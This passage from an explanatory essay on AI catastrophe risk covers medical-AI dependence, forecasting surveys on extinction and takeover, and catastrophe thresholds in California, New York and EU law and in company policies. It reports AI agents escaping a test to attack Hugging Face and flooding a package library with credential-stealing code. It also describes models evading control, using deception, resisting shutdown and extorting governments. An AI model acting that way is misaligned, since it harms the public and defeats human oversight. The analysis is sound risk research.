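There would also have to be no fallback, and the evidence so far points against that. Without AI, the Polish doctors still found adenomas at nearly four fifths of their earlier rate, and the Norwegians did about as well as before. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that some hospitals are already adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills. The fallback would be much weaker after a generation of never-skilling, or for treatments that no human could manage.

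A supplier would have to be misaligned to deliberately use patients' dependence as leverage. But a war, a bankruptcy or a software fault could cut off care without the supplier intending any harm, and there is far better evidence for these events than for deliberate leverage.

Even together, these would probably not cause extinction. People lived without effective medicine for most of history, although around half of all children died before adulthood. A sudden, worldwide loss of medical AI could kill the patients who relied on it most and leave everyone else with poor care for the decade or more it takes to train new specialists. The leverage case could instead end in disempowerment, if governments gave up control rather than let millions of patients die. Dependence could also make recovery from some other disaster less likely.

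### What a test withdrawal could measure

Hospitals could find out how dependent they are by switching the AI off for a while. The obvious measurement is how far performance drops on that day, but this mixes two things. Let *B* be performance before the AI arrived, *A* performance with it and *U* unaided performance afterwards. Then

*A* − *U* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *U*)

The first bracket is what the AI adds, and the second is what people have lost. Only the second is a sign of dependence, because a hospital that merely returns to its old standard has lost a benefit and nothing more. The two colonoscopy studies illustrate the difference, in percentage points calculated from their unadjusted rates:

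| Doctors | Drop without AI (*A* − *U*) | Added by AI (*A* − *B*) | Skill lost (*B* − *U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2.9 | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Norway, less experienced | 3.2 | 7.6 | −4.4 |
| Norway, experienced | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

Taking the AI away lowered detection by about the same amount in Poland and among the less experienced Norwegians. The Polish doctors had apparently become worse than when they started, while these Norwegians were still slightly better. To tell these situations apart, a hospital needs to measure *B*, its doctors' unaided performance, before it installs the AI.

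A longer test could also measure how quickly skill returns, which matters more for recoverability than the size of the first drop. If doctors recover after two weeks of practice, a hospital needs a plan to cover those weeks. Otherwise, it may need to keep some staff regularly practising without AI. The test should also count delays and cancelled treatments, since a department can maintain its accuracy by seeing fewer patients. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody checks. Accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade had forgotten several routine tasks by the time it was removed.

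Withdrawing a useful AI could harm patients, so hospitals could first test withdrawal on recorded examinations and in simulations, then in low-risk procedures with a second doctor watching. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Even a brief withdrawal might be too dangerous for a treatment that only AI can run, and being unable to test withdrawal safely would itself show that the hospital is dependent.

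Small tests would still understate the danger of a worldwide failure. A hospital that switches off its AI for a week can send difficult cases to nearby hospitals, borrow staff and turn the system back on in an emergency. None of that would be possible if every hospital lost the same system on the same day.

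## What forecasters and researchers were asked, and what they answered

Nobody can run a trial AI takeover, so most estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are come from asking people, and their answers vary enormously. In 2023, two small groups that had spent weeks debating the same arguments gave median probabilities of 0.12% and 20% for the same event. Other surveys covered different events, and one of the best-known figures combines extinction with a loss of power that leaves everyone alive.

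### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Specialists in AI and other dangers took part alongside superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually months rather than decades ahead. Both groups estimated the chance of a catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and of extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000.

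The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. These medians are imprecise because few people took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report 95% intervals for extinction of 0.49% to 10% among the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% among the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

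Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not spent long enough considering the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project to find out whether more contact between the two groups would help.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The new project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. In the tournament, each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected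 them to put that chance above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The work lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum and made forecasts.

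Their main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which the question did not count.

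The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the two medians do not represent experts or forecasters in general. The study found that the initial gap between the medians hardly closed.

### What the definition left out

For this forecast, AI had to cause at least one of three things by 2100:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years.
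- The human population falls below one million and stays there for at least a million years.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the second condition requires a fall of around 99%. Suppose misaligned AIs take over, the economy grows a hundredfold, and five billion people live comfortably with no say over anything important and no way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this permanent disempowerment, and Ord might well call it an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as one under the definition used in 2023. A human zoo of a few thousand people would count if it lasted long enough, but a sealed shelter holding billions would not if the AIs outside kept world output high.

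Ryan Greenblatt made this objection in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected that, by default, the economy would expand massively and whoever held power would keep some people alive. In one of his examples, AIs kill billions of people while seizing power, then give the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, enough to support an enormous population. In another, AIs negotiate legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything without killing anyone. He acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the second case is. Someone who shared his view and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from takeover at 40% would have had to answer about 10%.

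The institute replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's but, after interviewing experts, could not find a satisfactory rule for deciding whether an unrecoverable dystopia had occurred. Its concerned advisers also thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger. Nobody in 2100 could verify what would happen over the next million years, but economists and statisticians do measure output and population.

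As a check, the organisers also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median rose to 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The groups therefore disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. But this question also excludes cases where humans lose power without bloodshed, so it only partly addresses Greenblatt's objection.

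### Thirty and forty per cent over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider group of bad outcomes. These were AI causing human extinction, whether on purpose, by accident or through human misuse; AI halving the population; and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 through misuse, accidents or misalignment. The median sceptic gave these outcomes a combined chance of 30% over the next 1,000 years, and the median concerned participant gave them 40%.

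The two groups look close to agreement here, but the question differs from the main one in both its outcomes and its period. The answers for shorter periods help to separate the two changes:

| Outcome and period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the wider outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the wider outcomes, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
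| Any of the wider outcomes, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the wider outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30% because each median can come from a different person.)

Adding more outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline reduced the ratio of the concerned group's probability to the sceptics' from about 170 to less than five, but widened the gap between them from 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap fell to 10 points only with the longer period, because the sceptics placed most of their probability after 2100 and the concerned group placed almost none there.

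The groups also had different disasters in mind. The concerned group's median forecasts for extinction by AI before 2100 were 12% for deliberate extinction and 3% for accidental extinction, while the sceptics' were 0.02% and 0.01%. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% must therefore have come from the possibility of a smaller population or miserable lives. The sceptics gave one of these outcomes, a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, a higher probability than the concerned group did (4% against 2%).

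The sceptics' answers to the wider question show that they did not consider AI harmless. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the answers do not show that the two groups nearly agreed about extinction, or about anything that people alive today might see. The question also does not measure disempowerment, because the comfortable but powerless population would probably rate its life above 4 out of 10 and so would not count here either.

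### When AI becomes the main force in the world

In the project's question most closely related to takeover, participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This required AI to have at least as much power over people as people had over other animals in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

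Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics expected the remaining tasks to matter a great deal, and robots to lag behind software. They gave a median chance of about 20% that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its price or a collective decision. The concerned group's median was 4%.

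Greenblatt found these dates hard to interpret. He asked whether the question included people who defer to AI advisers that represent their interests, people who slowly turn themselves into artificial minds, and people who hand their resources to carefully chosen AI successors. None of these is a takeover by misaligned AI, and some people would welcome them. He suggested asking about capability instead, for example when AIs would be as far beyond present-day humans as humans are beyond field mice.

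The institute agreed that its wording was highly imperfect, and some participants said they would not necessarily mind being displaced. The 405-year gap shows that the two groups expected very different futures, but it is not a forecast of when people will lose control against their will.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 possible cruxes, events by 2030 that would change the participants' minds.

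The question that would do most to bring the groups' views closer was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it did not, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to about 23%. For a typical pair, learning the answer would remove only about 5% of their disagreement on average.

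Other cruxes affected only one group's forecast. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%. The sceptics' median would not change, because they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

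Readers of the summary disagreed about what the failure to persuade meant. One reader, a superforecaster, argued that if a long argument fails to persuade careful people after many hours, its supporters should trust it less. Another replied that the organisers had picked these people for their scepticism, and that they had earned their forecasting records on political questions that resolved within months. The first reader answered that the superforecasters in the original tournament, who were not picked for scepticism, had not been much persuaded either.

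That answer has some force against near-certainty of disaster, but it does little to support a figure as low as 0.12%, and the superforecaster who gave the answer did not claim that it did. The few forecasts that anyone can check so far do not favour the sceptics. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

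Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group of forecasters. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outdo people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Predicting next year's test scores accurately is some evidence that they understand AI, but little evidence that they can predict whether AIs would kill anyone.

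### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023, and 15% of those contacted took part.

Each participant received one of three similar questions, so that the effect of wording could be tested. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

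| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. Neither figure is wrong, but a journalist who reports the mean instead of the median can make the risk look about three times as high.

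These questions cover extinction and disempowerment together. A researcher who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of permanent disempowerment gives the same answer, 10%, as one who thinks the reverse. News reports that call the 5% a chance of extinction therefore overstate what respondents said. Researchers may also have interpreted the word "similarly" differently. Some may have counted a future in which humans live comfortably but without power, while others may have left it out because they considered it less severe than extinction.

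Respondents also gave probabilities for the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that it will exist. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean 9%. Grace and colleagues show in the later journal version that the median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, although the mean was higher in 2022, at 14%. They also mention a 2019 survey of 524 researchers that found a median of 2% for the same kind of outcome. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, lists another round in 2024, whose results were still to come.

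### What a change of wording can do

The second row of the AI Impacts table should not be higher than the first. If people's inability to control AI causes a disaster, then AI advances have caused one too, so the narrower cause cannot be more likely than the broader one. Yet the mean was 3.2 points higher. The standard error of that difference, from the spread of answers in each group, is

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 points

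so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular disaster to mind and made it seem more likely.

Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is framed. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but their forecast for every *occupation* did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so one might expect the two dates to be close.

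The most extreme case comes from a related study of college graduates. Grace and colleagues report that the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million, depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave far lower answers after seeing the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and have often thought about the subject, so the effect on them may be much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

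Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that gave the audience of an event at Harvard a version of the first AI Impacts question.

The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists explanations for the gap, including a self-selected audience, an added condition that AI development goes on "unimpeded", answers in ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

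### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a round from May and June 2026. The round used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of people within five years, but this time AI had to be the direct cause. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

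| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are medians for a disaster that kills more than 800 million people. They include extinction and much smaller death tolls, but exclude futures in which AIs take control without mass killing. They are also conditional on the scenario, whereas the AI experts in 2022 gave an unconditional 12% by 2100. The lower figures therefore do not show that experts have become less worried.

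For smaller harms, superforecasters gave the highest estimates and the public the lowest, the reverse of the usual order. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public's figure was 35%. Asked about one political outcome, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That outcome is closer to disempowerment than a death toll is, but humans would probably still hold power.

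Combining the two rows of the table using the probability of each scenario could easily go wrong, as an earlier LEAP question shows. Experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario, and their average prediction was 23%. The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, while being sure that most of the panel would reject that description. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the mistake, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

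A larger panel used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets people revise their answers after seeing the group's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify.

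### "Could kill all humans"

In a September 2026 post on X, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. He gave this personal estimate after a colleague resigned over the dangers of superintelligence. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes the post via the BBC.

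The statement changed as it spread. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left out "more than", and the article added that the figure applied "without proper safeguards" and that Hubinger considered the current risk low. A 10% chance if nobody takes precautions is a milder claim than a 10% chance that already accounts for the precautions people will probably take. The word "could" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that AI would be able to kill everyone or that it would actually do so. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported the statement as a forecast of human extinction, which is the more natural reading.

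On that reading, his figure covers a different outcome from most of the others:

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answer | Does a comfortable but powerless humanity count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | No |
| Sceptics and concerned, 2023 | Extinction, or a million years of collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% and 20% | No |
| The same two groups | Extinction, halved population or very low well-being | 1,000 years | 30% and 40% | No |
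| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% | Yes, if they judged it severe enough |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) | No |
| Hubinger, 2026 | All humans killed | Ten years | More than 10% | No |

Some of these answers can still be compared. If AI killed everyone by 2036, more than 10% of people would have died within some five-year period, so Hubinger's figure implies a chance of more than 10% for the LEAP catastrophe by 2050. The median LEAP expert gave 5%, even with rapid progress, so Hubinger is more pessimistic than that expert, whatever he thinks about later decades. He is not necessarily more pessimistic than the concerned group of 2023, because the same person could consistently give extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

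His figure also doesn't directly measure the chance of a takeover that leaves survivors. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, a 10% chance of extinction from takeover requires at least a 40% chance of takeover. Someone who expects nearly every takeover to kill everyone could give the same 10% while putting the chance of takeover only slightly higher.

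## The thresholds for catastrophe in laws and company policies

Under California law, an AI risk can be catastrophic if it threatens the lives of more than 50 people. In the LEAP forecasts of 2026, a catastrophe had to kill more than 800 million, about 16 million times as many. The forecasters were asking about global disasters, whereas California's legislators were deciding which dangers AI companies must plan for and report. But the California definition covers only a few causes and excludes any harm that injures nobody and destroys no property.

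### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results:

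- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
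- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies. The law does not prohibit companies from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

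A second definition, the "critical safety incident", determines what developers must report. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and any loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts if it leads to death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it outside a test to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

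New York's definition of catastrophic risk is identical to the one in California's SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

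The earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final law halved the casualty threshold but dropped the ban, so it was not stricter overall. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

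### Europe's named risks

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offences; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code does not set a minimum number of deaths for any of them.

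The code treats loss of control as a risk in itself, and defines it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's law treats it as one possible cause of a catastrophe, and counts the risk as catastrophic only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses could follow. The code also covers manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which could happen without anyone being hurt.

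Reporting depends on a separate definition, which Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
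- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches. The code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

These definitions cover more than California's, but companies can find it harder to tell what they must report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack involving about 700 AI agents. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a library of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported only the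 July attack. "Property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the guidelines that add cybersecurity breaches are not binding.

### What the companies count

Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and choose those thresholds by considering how much harm the ability could cause.

| Framework | Measure of harm | Dangers covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level |
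| Anthropic, original 2023 policy | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model | Deliberate misuse, and models acting against their designers' intentions | Stricter security and deployment rules as models become more capable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | "Severe harm", with no fixed number | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, models that undermine human control | A review of safeguards when a model reaches a critical level |

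The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's. The frameworks that SB 53 requires must use the law's own definition of catastrophic risk, so a company cannot comply by planning only for disasters that kill thousands.

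Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the concerns about political influence because it covers manipulation. Its threshold is a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where the change is likely to cause harm on a severe scale. The framework does not specify how much lost influence would count as harm on that scale.

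### Three test cases

Three hypothetical outcomes illustrate the differences. In the first, an AI that controls railway signals makes a mistake that kills 100 passengers. In the second, a national health service can no longer work without one AI system, which is running well. In the third, people keep their incomes and their right to vote, but officials follow AI advice on everything important and voters can no longer change what the government does.

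| Definition | Rail accident | Dependent health service | Lost political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only with a listed cause, such as evading control | No | No |
| EU "serious incident" | Yes | No, unless it fails | No, unless someone breaches duties that protect rights |
| EU code's four named risks | Only if it involves one of them | No, unless people lose control of the system | Possibly, through manipulation or loss of control |
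| OpenAI | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's 2023 definition | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the ability involved | No | Possibly, through manipulation |

The rail accident kills enough people to meet the California and New York thresholds, but its cause probably does not qualify. The AI has not helped to make a weapon. An honest mistake is not murder or assault, and the laws do not list manslaughter. The accident would count if the AI had overridden staff who were trying to stop the trains, because it would then have evaded its user's control. Neither law defines loss of control, so a regulator could argue that some malfunctions also qualify. In Europe, a single death would be enough if the Act covered the model.

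The health service's dependence on AI meets none of these definitions while the AI keeps working, because they mostly cover events, not ongoing conditions. A later breakdown that killed patients would be a serious incident in Europe. In California, SB 53 would cover it only if the model had done one of the things the law lists. Extortion is one of them, so the law would cover a misaligned AI that threatened to stop treating patients unless governments obeyed it, but not an ordinary software fault that killed the same patients.

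In the third case, nobody dies and no property is lost. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so they would not cover a government that lawfully replaced its police and officials with AI. Under the EU definition, taking away people's right to vote could breach fundamental rights, but in this case people still have that right. The code's manipulation risk might apply if AI had distorted what voters believed, but it fits less well if officials and voters simply found the advice useful and stopped questioning it. An appendix to the code mentions risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. These are closer to the problem, but they are not among the four risks that every company must assess.

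### The case for counting deaths and dollars

A company can be fined only for breaking a rule that a court can apply. Judges have long decided whether someone died, what property was worth and whether a defendant contributed to the damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the law's catastrophic-risk standard turns an abstract debate about safety into a duty that regulators and courts can evaluate. But a court deciding whether a nation had lost "meaningful influence" would have to determine how much influence its people had before and whether they gave it up willingly. Governments could also abuse a vague rule by treating AI-assisted criticism as a threat to democracy.

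The Forecasting Research Institute had the same difficulty and could not find a satisfactory test for an unrecoverable dystopia. A bad definition would matter more in law, because companies would face penalties under it.

A narrow law can also be a useful first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. Legislators risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act too early, and leaving people unprotected if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose what they know helps legislators write better rules later.

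But the numerical thresholds are less objective than they look, because most of SB 53's duties depend on whether a disaster is foreseeable, not on deaths counted afterwards, and the developer is the first to judge that. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar criticism of incident reporting. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical harm or a catastrophe to have happened already. The fourth requires the developer to decide whether its model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer cannot judge with confidence. So an agent could escape from a test and attack another company without triggering a report.

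### Harms that never cross the line

Suppose a medical AI makes a subtle error that kills ten patients in each of 1,000 hospitals over several years. The error kills 10,000 people, but if each hospital counts as a separate incident, none reaches California's threshold. A prosecutor might argue that one faulty model caused a single incident, but that incident would still have to involve one of the causes listed in the law.

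The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made the first part of that argument easier, because it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The enacted law keeps only "single incident". The draft also had a higher threshold, 100 people, so the enacted law covers smaller sudden disasters but fewer slow ones.

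A dollar threshold also misses much economic harm. SB 53 excludes falls in the value of shares, so a trillion-dollar stock market crash would not count by itself. The wages people lose when AI replaces them are probably not "property" either. These limits make sense for a law about accidents, since otherwise any successful product that ruined a competitor might count as a catastrophe. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose their work and then their political leverage, could finish without triggering a report.

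Lower thresholds would not solve this. Even a law that counted a single death or one dollar of damage would not cover an outcome in which people live comfortably but have no influence. That would require a different kind of measure.

SB 53 has no regular procedure for updating its definition of catastrophic risk. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the requirement doesn't extend to catastrophic risk.

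### Measures of control and reversibility

Some proposals would require companies to report observable events without waiting for deaths. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require a report whenever a model bypasses its developer's controls, carries out a cyberattack on its own, or damages or disrupts critical infrastructure, even if no one is hurt. It also wants the requirement to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because more efficient training could soon produce very capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

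A similar approach could work for dependence. Regulators could require hospitals to report how well they function when they switch off their AI as a test, though neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this.

California may soon change its law. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack. The resulting recommendations, published in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are not yet law. They include standards set by the state instead of the companies, wider incident reporting, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors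 without human input.

In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, described a proposed ballot measure that would create a state AI Safety Commission. The office says companies would have to submit plans for protecting people from harms including "workforce displacement, safety risks, and loss of human control", and the commission could issue, change or revoke their annual certificates. The law would then cover slow harms without setting a numerical threshold for them. But the commission would have to judge whether each plan was good enough, so the measure would give up some of the certainty that makes thresholds based on deaths and dollars attractive.

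The EU's reference to "irreversible" disruption is the only explicit test of reversibility in these legal definitions, and it applies only after a disruption has happened. California's November recommendations would address reversibility in advance, by requiring companies to have verified ways of shutting down their models and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power would help most while people can still manage without the model. If a health service had no way to treat its patients without the model, shutting it down would cause some of them to die.

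## How bad each outcome is compared with extinction

In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AIs that may outperform their supervisors, posted that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios quoted the post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The next day, Sebastian Benthall asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) what could possibly be similarly bad.

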